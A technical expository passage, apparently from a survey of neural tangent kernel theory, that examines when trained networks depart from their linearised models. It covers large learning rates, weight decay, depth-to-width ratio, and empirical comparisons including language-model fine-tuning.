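A simpler repair is to train the classifier on the squared loss with labels $\pm1$. A regression bound then limits the classification error too. Wherever the predictor has the opposite sign to $f^*$, it is at least $|f^*(x)|$ away from $f^*$, and $|f^*(x)|$ equals the extra probability of an error at that input. The classifier's error rate therefore exceeds the best possible rate by at most the square root of the excess risk. For example, an excess risk of 0.01 means an error rate at most 10 percentage points above the best possible.

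### Learning rates too large for the linearised model

Gradient descent with a large step can increase the loss, which gradient flow never does. Let $\nu$ be the largest eigenvalue of $K/n$. Each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the linearised model's error along the corresponding eigenvector by $1-\eta\nu$, so the linearised model converges only if $\eta<2/\nu$. Since $\nu$ is at most the average diagonal entry of $K$, any $\eta$ below 2 divided by that average is safe. For the two-layer ReLU kernel with $\tfrac12$ on its diagonal, this means any $\eta$ below 4.

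Above the threshold the linearised model diverges, but the real network may not. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explain why with a model that they can solve exactly, the network $f=u\cdot v/\sqrt m$ with one training input of 1 and a label of 0. Its output and kernel follow

$$f_{t+1}=\Big(1-\eta\nu_t+\frac{\eta^2f_t^2}{m}\Big)f_t,\qquad \nu_{t+1}=\nu_t+\frac{\eta f_t^2}{m}(\eta\nu_t-4).$$

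With $m=1{,}000$, $f_0=1$ and $\nu_0=2$, the threshold is $\eta=1$. At $\eta=0.5$, the output is almost zero after one step and the kernel has changed by less than 0.1%. At $\eta=1.5$, the output's magnitude roughly doubles at each of the first few steps and reaches 19 after five, raising the loss from 0.5 to 185. By then $f_t^2/m$ is no longer small and the kernel falls quickly, to 0.56 after six steps and eventually to about 0.12. Once $\eta\nu_t$ is well below 2, the loss goes to zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect.

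The coupling proof fails here because it relies on the training error never growing. The error instead grows to order $\sqrt m$, and correcting an error that large moves the weights far enough to change the kernel at any width. Widening the network from 1,000 to a million neurons delays the fall by only about five steps. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) adds that the transition at $2/\nu_0$ becomes sharper as the network widens.

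In the solvable model, training diverges once $\eta$ exceeds $4/\nu_0$. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that the limit was about $12/\nu_0$ in ReLU networks. In a fully connected network on MNIST and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, they also saw the loss rise for fewer than ten steps and the top eigenvalue fall below $2/\eta$. Test accuracy was often best between the two thresholds, but for one convolutional network this advantage disappeared when they used the same total training time $\eta T$ for every learning rate. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) finds a catapult effect under logistic and exponential loss too, depending on whether the classes are separable.

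Keeping $\eta$ below $2/\nu_0$ restores the correspondence in a wide enough network. It may also be possible to keep a larger learning rate, because after the catapult the kernel of the solvable model stops changing and training is linear again. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked this on 512 MNIST images by linearising a ReLU network after ten steps instead of at the start. The linearised model matched the network's accuracy for learning rates up to about $4/\nu_0$.

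But the new kernel depends on the training labels, and regression theorems assume a kernel chosen without them. One could run the catapult on half of the data and continue training on the other half. A theorem for fixed features would then apply to the second stage, with the network's output at the end of the first stage subtracted from the labels. The resulting bound would depend on the new kernel's eigenvalues, which are unknown before training.

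### Kernels that turn towards the labels

A step size below the initial threshold may become too large later in training. In ordinary networks the top eigenvalue often rises until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then fluctuates around that value, a state known as the edge of stability. In a lazy network the eigenvalue would stay where it started, so a rise shows that the kernel is changing.

Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, tracked the eigenvectors as well. They measured the kernel's alignment with the labels,

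$$\frac{y^\top Ky}{\|y\|_2^2\,\|K\|_F},$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the root of the sum of the squared entries. The alignment is 1 if $K$ is a multiple of $yy^\top$. For the two inputs at 60 degrees, it is 0.89 for equal labels and 0.45 for opposite ones.

Larger learning rates led to higher final alignment in linear networks, a four-layer network and a vision transformer, even though training stopped at about the same loss. The top eigenvectors accounted for more of the labels. Most of the gain came while the top eigenvalue was falling. In the four-layer network, trained to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images, alignment rose by 0.029 over six steps as the top eigenvalue fell, then dropped by 0.021 over the next fifteen as the eigenvalue rose again.

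For a two-layer linear network, Jiang and colleagues derive the kernel matrix in the form $c^2X^\top X+vv^\top$, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs and $cv$ is the list of training outputs. Once the network fits the labels, $v=y/c$, and the kernel becomes

$$c^2X^\top X+\frac1{c^2}\,yy^\top .$$

The first part does not depend on the labels and the second is fully aligned with them, so a smaller $c$ aligns the kernel more closely with the labels. The analysis shows that the phase in which the eigenvalue falls contributes to this alignment.

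They also found that a normalised version of $y^\top K^{-1}y$, the quantity in the bound of Arora and colleagues, fell suddenly at the same moments, and that test loss improved after the oscillations. That bound holds only for a kernel fixed before seeing the labels, so putting the trained kernel into it gives no guarantee. For example, with 1,000 random labels of $\pm1$ and the kernel matrix $yy^\top+\tfrac12I$, $y^\top K^{-1}y$ is about 1 and the leading term of the bound is $\sqrt{2/1000}\approx0.045$, although nobody can predict random labels better than by guessing. The drop in $y^\top K^{-1}y$ is still a useful description of what the network has learned, and a reason to expect that the bound for the initial kernel is too pessimistic.

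### Depth comparable to width

The theorems on the gap fix the number of layers $L$ and then let the width grow. If the two grow together, the kernel stays random even at the start of training. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, prove for fully connected ReLU networks with the usual starting variance that

$$\frac{\mathbb E\,k_0(x,x)^2}{(\mathbb E\,k_0(x,x))^2}\;\approx\;e^{5L/m}$$

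up to constant factors. A deterministic kernel would give exactly 1. The quantity that matters is thus the ratio of depth to width.

Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, calculate the exact limit as depth and width grow in proportion. With $\ell=L/m$ and an input dimension much smaller than the width, it is

$$\frac{e^{5\ell}}{2\ell}\Big(1-\frac{1-e^{-4\ell}}{4\ell}\Big).$$

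The table converts this into the standard deviation of $k_0(x,x)$ across random initialisations, as a fraction of its mean. The formula is only approximate for networks with as few as ten layers.

| Layers | Width | $L/m$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 6% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 67% |
| 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 240% |

When $L/m$ is small, the standard deviation is about $1.9\sqrt{L/m}$. A ten-layer network needs about 370,000 neurons per layer to bring it down to 1%. If the layers have different widths, the sum of $1/m_j$ over the layers replaces $L/m$, so a single narrow layer can cause most of the variation. For example, nine layers of 1,000 neurons and one of 10 have a sum of 0.109, the same as ten layers of about 92 neurons.

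The step of the proof that fails first is the replacement of the random kernel by its infinite-width limit. The kernel's stability during training suffers too. After one gradient step on a single example, the relative change in $k(x,x)$ is on average about

$$\frac{L^2}{md}\,e^{5L/m}$$

per unit of learning rate, again up to constants. At a fixed depth this shrinks like $1/m$, as the lazy regime requires. If depth, width and input dimension all grow in proportion, it does not shrink.

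Computing $k_0(x,x)$ for several random initialisations reveals the problem before training. A large output factor does not fix it, because the factor cancels from the ratio above and the kernel still varies between initialisations. Seleznova and Kutyniok note that when the initial variances are above the usual value, the output factor would have to grow exponentially with depth to make training lazy.

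With starting variances below the usual value, the random variation disappears as depth and width grow together, and the kernel does not change in the first step, but it becomes nearly useless. With half the usual variance, 30 layers, inputs of length 1 and an input dimension equal to the width, the gradients with respect to the weights contribute about $6\times10^{-8}$ to the average of $k_0(x,x)$. The biases contribute 2, half of which comes from the output bias, which adds the same constant to every kernel entry. A kernel whose entries are all equal can only learn a constant function. Hayou and colleagues found the same loss of information by taking the width to infinity first. They show that residual networks lose the information more slowly, at a polynomial rate in the depth, whatever their starting variances.

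A favourable first step does not guarantee that the whole run is lazy. Seleznova and Kutyniok trained networks with 20 layers of 300 neurons on MNIST, and the kernel generally changed, even in networks that started with small variances. It developed larger values for pairs of images from the same class.

According to Hanin and Nica, deep networks with a large $L/m$ are hard to train, so the practical case is a small but nonzero ratio. They conjecture that such networks are stable and learn features weakly. For these networks, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, compute the first-order corrections to the infinite-width kernel for arbitrary inputs, and the results match randomly drawn networks from widths of about 20 upwards. For ReLU networks, the mean of $k_0(x,x)$ needs no correction. Turning these kernel corrections into an error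 bound for the trained network would take a further argument.

### Weight decay and distance from the start

Weight decay adds $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, which turns linear regression into ridge regression. It also makes the linearised model of a wide network approximate kernel ridge regression when the untrained output is zero and scaling all the weights by $c$ scales the output by $c^q$. In that case $\theta_0\cdot\nabla f(x;\theta_0)=q f(x;\theta_0)=0$, so the linearised output is $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\theta$, and penalising $\|\theta\|^2$ is ordinary ridge regression.

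The network itself behaves differently, because the decay also shrinks the starting weights, from which the features are built. The shrinkage multiplies every weight by $e^{-\lambda t}$, every gradient by $e^{-(q-1)\lambda t}$ and the kernel, a product of two gradients, by the square of that. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with $L_2$ regularization*, derive the resulting equations at infinite width:

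$$k_t=e^{-2(q-1)\lambda t}k_0,\qquad \frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_i k_t(x,x_i)\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big)-q\lambda f_t(x).$$

The derivation relies on a conjecture about wide networks that has been proved only for polynomial activations. For a two-layer ReLU network ($q=2$) with $\lambda=0.001$, the kernel shrinks to 82% of its initial size by $t=100$, 14% by $t=1{,}000$ and 0.005% by $t=5{,}000$. As the kernel shrinks, the pull towards the labels weakens but the pull towards zero does not, so the output eventually decays to zero.

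With weight decay, the coupling proof fails at the step that bounds how far the weights move from their starting values. A two-layer network with 10,000 neurons and 100 inputs has about a million weights and a starting norm of about 1,000. By $t=100$, decay at $\lambda=0.001$ alone has moved the weights a distance of 96. This distance grows with the width $m$ like $\sqrt m$, the same rate as the distance over which the gradients stay nearly constant, so making the network wider does not fix the problem.

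The sign that L2 regularisation with coefficient $\lambda$ has broken the correspondence is that test accuracy peaks after a time proportional to $1/\lambda$ and may then decline. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari found this scaling in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, with the product of the learning rate and $\lambda$ varying over six orders of magnitude. Their residual networks were not necessarily in the lazy regime, but the scaling still agreed with the infinite-width calculation.

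With weight decay $\lambda$, a bound for early-stopped kernel gradient flow still applies if training ends well before time $1/\lambda$. For a stopping time of 100, a two-layer network needs $\lambda$ below about $5\times10^{-5}$ to keep the kernel within 1% of its initial value. The limit on $\lambda$ is lower for deeper networks, because the exponent in the kernel's decay contains $q-1$, and for larger samples, because the stopping time grows with $n$. For training without early stopping, *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) finds that weight decay leaves a useful predictor at infinite width only under a scaling that allows feature learning.

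In one apparent exception, *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) proves that infinitely wide two-layer networks with weight decay and a large output factor converge as they do in the lazy regime if training also adds random noise to the gradients. The noise probably explains the exception, because it spreads the weights out while the decay pulls them in, and the two can balance at a distribution like the starting one.

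Without noise, the remedy is to penalise the distance from the starting weights, as Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, propose. Write $\Delta=\theta-\theta_0$, let the starting output be zero and let $J$ again hold the gradients at the training inputs. Setting the gradient of $\frac1{2n}\|J\Delta-y\|^2+\frac\lambda2\|\Delta\|^2$ to zero gives

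$$\Delta=J^\top(JJ^\top+n\lambda I)^{-1}y,$$
$$\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\Delta=k(x,X)(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}y .$$

The second line is the kernel ridge predictor. Hu and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the linearised model converges to it if the step size is small enough.

They also give an equivalent method that leaves the weights unpenalised. Each training example gets its own trainable variable $b_i$, and training fits $f(x_i)+\sqrt{n\lambda}\,b_i$ to the label. The variables are discarded after training. They play the same role as the narrow spikes in the section on noisy data, because each is a feature that is nonzero at one training input and zero everywhere else.

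The penalty also makes the gap bound easier to prove. For smooth activations, the theorem in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* covers the penalised squared loss too, and with the penalty it does not need the kernel matrix to have a positive smallest eigenvalue. The penalty directly limits how far the weights move, by the inequality given above for cross-entropy. With labels between $-1$ and 1 and $\lambda=0.01$, they move at most 10, however close together the training inputs are.

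Hu and colleagues' generalisation bound for the ridge predictor avoids the trouble that noise caused for the bound of Arora and colleagues. Let $r=n\lambda$, let $\tau$ be the size of the noise and let $y$ now stand for the clean labels, which the learner never sees. For the same losses as in that bound, the error on clean data is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt r+O(1)}2\sqrt{\frac{y^\top K^{-1}y}{n}}+O\!\Big(\frac{\tau}{\sqrt r}\Big)$$

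plus terms that vanish as $n$ grows. A stronger penalty raises the first term and lowers the second. For a target in the RKHS, $y^\top K^{-1}y$ stays bounded, and choosing $r$ proportional to $\sqrt n$ makes the bound shrink like $n^{-1/4}$. For the absolute error, this corresponds to an excess risk of about $n^{-1/2}$, the rate for a target in the RKHS when nothing is known about the eigenvalue decay.

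In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a wide two-layer network separating fives from eights in MNIST had a much lower test error with either method than with neither, and about the same error as with early stopping. The weights stayed close to their initial values, and the distance they moved grew with the number of examples and the noise but not with the width, as the theory predicts. A standard 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels reached 88.9% accuracy with the extra variables and the squared loss, compared with 85.9% for early stopping. They think this network was probably not lazy, so the kernel bound does not explain its accuracy.

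## Testing a real network against its linear approximation

The theorems' conditions are sufficient but usually far stricter than necessary, so a network that violates them may still be lazy. Anyone who saved the network's starting weights can check this directly by measuring how much training changed the network and how much its predictions differ from those of its linearised model.

### Weights, activations and kernel

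The easiest quantity to compute is the relative change of the weights, $\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|/\|\theta_0\|$, where $\theta_0$ are the initial weights and $\theta_T$ the final ones. A large value suggests feature learning and a small one suggests lazy training, but neither is conclusive. A model that is linear in its weights equals its linearised model however far the weights move, and a small change in the weights can have a large effect in a deep network. For example, suppose a $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ weight matrix has independent random entries of variance $1/1{,}000$, so its norm (the root of the sum of squared entries) is about 32. Adding $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1, changes the matrix by only about 3%. But on the input $v$, it changes the layer's output by a vector of length 1, which is about as long as the original output.

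For ReLU networks one can also check which neurons switch on or off during training. Chizat and colleagues define the stability of activations as the share of neuron and test-input pairs in which the neuron's input has the same sign before and after training, averaged over the layers. The baseline is 50%, because unrelated signs would agree half the time. Chizat and colleagues treat values near 100% as strong evidence of linearisation, but the measure can miss changes in the kernel. In a deep linear network no neuron switches on or off, yet the kernel can still become more aligned with the labels, as Jiang and colleagues found for two layers.

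A more informative test is to compute the tangent kernel on a few hundred inputs, some of them held out, before and after training, and report the relative change $\|K_T-K_0\|_F/\|K_0\|_F$. For 500 images and ten output classes, the matrix has 5,000 rows. A large change rules out lazy training, but a small one is harder to interpret because the largest eigenvalues dominate the ratio, while the minimum-norm interpolant depends on the smallest.

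A kernel that barely changes does not guarantee a small gap. The bound $\epsilon t+\tfrac12\epsilon t^2$ for two fixed kernels that differ by at most $\epsilon$ also holds for one kernel that drifts by at most $\epsilon$. If the kernel's diagonal is $\tfrac12$ and its entries drift by 1% of that, the bound at $t=30$ is 2.4, which is too large to be useful. The true gap may be far smaller, but it has to be measured.

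A kernel computed partway through training has a different use. For example, *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) linearises a network at selected stages of its non-linear training to describe how it behaves near its current weights. This doesn't show whether the network stayed close to its starting kernel.

### Comparing the predictions

The direct test is to train the linearised model from the network's starting weights, with the same batches, learning rate and stopping time. The root-mean-square difference between the two models on held-out inputs estimates the network-to-kernel gap for the finite-width kernel. These inputs need no labels but must come from the same distribution. If a theorem gives the kernel predictor an excess risk of 0.01, the gap should be well below 0.1, the square root of that risk.

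Similar accuracies don't show that a network and its linear approximation make similar predictions. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of inputs. But if their accuracies differ by 28 percentage points, they must disagree on at least 28% of inputs.

Inserting the network's final weights into its Taylor expansion around its initial weights avoids a second training run. This measures the error of the expansion but misses the part of the gap that arises because the linearised model would have ended at different weights.

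Another test is to subtract the network's initial output from its output, multiply the difference by a factor $\alpha$, and divide the loss by $\alpha^2$. If the network was already lazy, raising $\alpha$ should hardly change its predictions. If accuracy falls and training still reaches a similar loss, the network was not lazy at its original scale. Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence that it was lazy, because a lazy network and one that learns features can be equally accurate.

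These results hold for one sample size. Checking whether the gap shrinks fast enough for a convergence rate to carry over requires runs at several sample sizes and widths. Anyone with enough held-out labels can measure a particular network's test error directly and doesn't need a bound for it. Comparing the network with its linear approximation is useful for deciding whether to trust kernel theory's predictions about other sample sizes or noise levels.

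### Accuracy as a network becomes lazy

Chizat and colleagues ran the output-scale test on artificial data and on images. For the artificial data, a teacher network with three ReLU neurons labelled inputs from the unit sphere in 100 dimensions. A student network with 50 neurons and mirrored initialisation trained on 1,000 of these examples. Larger starting weights made the student's training lazier and raised its test loss, until the loss levelled off at that of the linearised model. The effect remained even with the best stopping time, so a lack of regularisation did not cause it.

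This fits the polynomial barrier for rotation-invariant kernels, which can learn little more than the linear part of the target from 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions. Like large starting weights, widening the student made the test loss worse when the output factor was $1/\sqrt m$. With a factor of $1/m$, where the neurons keep moving, the test loss stayed fairly close to zero.

For the image test, they trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha$ between 1 and $10^7$. Accuracy fell substantially as $\alpha$ grew and then levelled off. They then widened VGG-11 eightfold and a ResNet sevenfold to give the linearised versions a better chance of performing well, and trained these with cross-entropy.

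| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The standard and linearised networks therefore disagree on at least 28% of the test images for VGG-11 and at least 34% for the ResNet. We could learn little about such networks from any theorem about the linearised model. A linear method with random, untrained features had reached 84.2% accuracy, so the linearised networks were also poor by the standards of linear methods.

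The training accuracies show that the kernel is not the only cause of the poor results. A linearised model with far more weights than examples should be able to fit every label, and these fell far short. Chizat and colleagues trace this to poor conditioning. On 500 images, the largest 0.2% of the kernel's eigenvalues were about ten times the next ones, and the rest fell roughly like $1/i$. The smallest was several thousand times smaller than the largest, so plain gradient descent would need more than 10,000 steps to fit 99% of the slowest component, even with so few images. Images of random pixels gave a similar spectrum, so the problem seems to lie in the architecture. The experiment shows that these networks were not lazy, but it does not show how well their kernels would do if the regression were solved exactly.

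### Better kernels on the same images

Exact solutions did much better. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave an efficient algorithm for computing the infinite-width tangent kernel of convolutional networks. The kernel's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10 percentage points above that of earlier pure kernel methods and only 6 points below that of the matching finite network, trained without batch normalisation and similar additions. Chizat and colleagues cite 77.4% accuracy for this approach without data augmentation, and attribute this result to an architecture that avoids the conditioning problem.

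Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, enlarged the training set twentyfold, to a million examples, by adding altered copies of the images. The kernel matrix then has $10^{12}$ entries, and they spread the computation over many graphics processors. They reached 91.2% accuracy, the best result for a pure kernel method at the time. This is about the accuracy of the wide ResNet above, which used much less data.

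These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They show that a tangent kernel can predict well, so a bound on its error may be useful. They do not show that any finite network behaves like its kernel, because two models can be equally accurate and still make different predictions. Direct comparisons of accuracy have also given mixed results, according to *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022), which counts *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) among the main studies. The 2022 paper adds that the size of the dataset or the training settings can change which of the two is more accurate.

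### How the error falls with more data

Vyas and colleagues therefore compared whole learning curves. They trained a small convolutional network to separate dogs from horses, using realistic synthetic images to have enough of them. The set-up favoured the kernel description: it used the scaling under which training becomes lazy at infinite width, the squared loss, labels of $\pm1$ and learning rates at which the linearised model converges. They stopped each method at its best time and fitted a power law $n^{-\beta}$ to the test error.

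| Predictor | Exponent $\beta$ | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Finite-width kernel at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

The network kept its advantage in every variation tested. The exponent was 0.276 for a network a quarter as wide and 0.279 for one sixteen times as wide. It was 0.262 with a learning rate ten times lower and 0.333 with one three times higher. Training to convergence gave 0.292 for the network and 0.219 for the infinite-width kernel. Since the learning curves have different slopes, the kernel's error predicts the network's less accurately as data accumulate. The kernel's upper bounds may still hold for the network, because the network does better, but the kernel's convergence rate is wrong for the network and its lower bounds can fail.

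With 4,000 training examples, widening the network first lowered its test error and then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The finite-width kernel's test error approached the same value from above. On a second task, with 1,000 examples and widths up to 4,096, the network's performance worsened more clearly as it widened. The theory thus correctly predicts the test error that very wide networks approach, but networks of moderate width did better in these tasks.

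According to *Position* (2026), the theory predicts that an ordinary network will closely match its linearised model early in training, and that the match will improve with width and fade as the features change. Vyas and colleagues measured how long the match lasted. On 64,000 examples, the network and its initial kernel behaved alike for about 140 batches, roughly half of one pass through the data, in a run of 32 passes. After that they diverged, and a kernel extracted from the network kept improving at a steady rate on logarithmic axes. A bound for early stopping would have applied to this network only if training had stopped within that first half pass.

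The kernel extracted at the end of training describes the network much better. When fitted to as many examples as the network had trained on, it nearly matched the network's accuracy, even when the examples were fresh. A theorem for fixed features does apply to the predictor refitted on fresh examples, because the kernel does not depend on their labels. But no single extracted kernel explains the network's learning curve. Kernels taken from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 examples had learning-curve exponents of only about 0.1, and the extracted kernel kept improving as the network's training set grew to a million examples.

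### Widths used in practice

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested a condition much like the one in the coupling proof. The condition is that, within a certain distance of the starting weights, the matrix of gradients $J$ changes by at most a sixth of its smallest singular value. They checked this at random points at that distance. For a two-layer ReLU network with 16 training examples, the condition failed even at a width of 10 million. In theory, the change shrinks only like $m^{-1/6}$, where $m$ is the width, so making it ten times smaller takes a million times as many neurons. For a wide residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the condition failed by many orders of magnitude, and the violation grew with more data.

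A single failing point refutes the condition, but it does not prove that the network stops being lazy, because training does not move the weights in a random direction and may not move them nearly as far as the proof allows. The result mainly shows that this kind of proof will not cover realistic networks.

Their measurements of weight change are more informative. They trained networks on a sequence of tasks and recorded how much each forgot about the earlier ones. A lazy network should forget less. In two-layer networks, relative weight change approached zero and forgetting decreased as width grew. Wide residual networks trained for only a few epochs also forgot less when they were wider, but largely because they had learned less. With full training, the weight change remained large even beyond practical widths, and extra width no longer reduced forgetting. Laziness is therefore best measured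 at the end of the intended training run.

Wenger and colleagues also tried a kernel bound in an algorithm that chooses actions one at a time and learns from the rewards. The algorithm used a formula from kernel theory to set how much it explored. Even for three-layer networks, the formula's value soon became so large that the algorithm explored almost all the time, and it often did no better than random choice. Raising the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. Replacing the formula with a well-chosen constant worked best.

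### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Fine-tuning is a more promising case. The laziness criterion $\rho$ is proportional to the initial error $e$, and a pretrained model may already be nearly right on the new task. The remark by Simon and colleagues that fine-tuning may be close to linear rests partly on experiments by Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million weights, on 14 text classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. For each task they ran three tests:

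- The kernel predictor had to reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- The Taylor expansion at the fine-tuned weights had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The average distance between the kernel's entries before and after fine-tuning, in relative terms, had to stay below 2.

The kernel predictor passed the first test consistently on 12 tasks, and 8 tasks passed all three. With 64 examples per class, the kernel's accuracy was 89.2% against 89.7% for fine-tuning on SST-2, a task of judging whether a film review is positive. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, it was 77.8% against 93.2%. On news classification, the kernel did about as well as fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser, yet the Taylor expansion failed, so accuracy alone is not enough to test the linear approximation.

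The kernel stayed within about 3 points of fine-tuning when the model had to fill in a missing word in a prompt such as "It was [great/terrible]". On the same tasks, it fell up to 16 points behind when the model used a newly added output layer instead. This supports the explanation through $e$, since the prompt turns the task into something the model was already trained to do. Malladi and colleagues prove a version of this explanation, in which fine-tuning is lazy if the pretrained model solves the task perfectly in the infinite-width limit.

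The thresholds that Malladi and colleagues chose by hand are generous for transferring a bound. A relative change of 2 would let a typical kernel entry triple, as it did in the one-weight example with $\rho=1$, and recovering half of an improvement leaves a large gap. Adam is a further complication because early in training it behaves roughly like a method that uses only the signs of the gradients. Its kernel is therefore the inner product of one input's gradient with the signs of the other's, which a theorem about the ordinary tangent kernel does not describe.

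Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, measured the gap between a network and its linear approximation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with LoRA, which freezes each chosen weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. They also penalised the distance from the pretrained weights with strength $\lambda$. They found the following on SST-2.

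| Penalty $\lambda$ | Distance moved | Gap to the linearised model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

They conclude that the penalty brings the two models together with little loss of accuracy. The table supports this only for strong penalties. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 cut the distance moved to a fifth but widened the gap by 15%, so a shorter distance does not guarantee a smaller gap. The two models also remained far apart, with an average KL divergence between their predicted probabilities of 0.54 without the penalty and 0.32 at $\lambda=50$. For comparison, the divergence between a prediction of 95% and one of 50% is about 0.49. On a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the gap fell from 1.47 to 1.06, but accuracy also fell,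 from 79.7% to 74.6%. Their theorem assumes the squared loss and gradient descent, while the experiments used cross-entropy and a variant of Adam.

They also propose predicting performance from the kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to each. Computed from 32 examples, it ranked four tasks correctly by difficulty, from 2,320 for the hardest to about 10 for the easiest. But on one of these tasks, Yelp reviews, it ranged from 39 to 4,167 depending on which weights they trained, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair because the added constant should change with the choice of weights. As it stands, the condition number is more useful for judging how hard a task is than for deciding how to fine-tune for it.

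Larger models have had less testing. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) checks for laziness in LLaMA-3-8B, which has eight billion weights, to support a kernel analysis of training at selected token positions.

Where fine-tuning is lazy, a regression theorem for fixed features can apply, provided that the pretraining did not use the new labels. The network's starting output is not zero, but it is known, so one can subtract it from the labels. This subtraction made the target rougher when the weights were random, but here it should make the target smaller, because the pretrained model already predicts much of it. The eigenvalues in the theorem would have to be measured, since the proofs for random weights do not cover a pretrained kernel.

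### An estimate of the generalisation gap

In *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) estimate how much higher the test loss is than the training loss, rather than bounding the error. Their estimate is based on $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}C)$, where $H$ is the curvature of the loss in the weights and $C$ is the average outer product of the per-example gradients. For a correctly specified model, the two matrices are equal and the trace is the number of weights. The classical derivation of this formula fails for neural networks in general, but they argue that it becomes valid in the lazy regime.

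Across more than 5,000 networks, covering 12 architectures and four datasets, the estimate correlated well with the measured difference when the network had many more weights than examples. For some small non-linear networks with fewer weights than examples, the correlation vanished or reversed. In one hyperparameter search, selecting by the estimate gave the best of the candidate settings, while selecting by the usual validation loss gave the third best.

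The link with laziness is weaker than the title of Naganuma and colleagues' paper suggests. They judge closeness to the regime by the ratio of weights to examples, but acknowledge that this is not sufficient and that measuring the kernel's change would be better. By this ratio, their closest network is VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with about 3,400 weights per example. Yet the widened VGG-11 that Chizat and colleagues trained on the same images lost 28 points of accuracy when linearised. Linear networks with only 0.02 weights per example also showed a strong correlation.

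The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimiser, but a linearised model with more weights than examples has infinitely many. The matrix $H$ then has no inverse, so computing the formula requires adding a small multiple of the identity to $H$. Naganuma and colleagues also estimate the trace from validation data, but the same data could be used to measure the loss on new examples directly.
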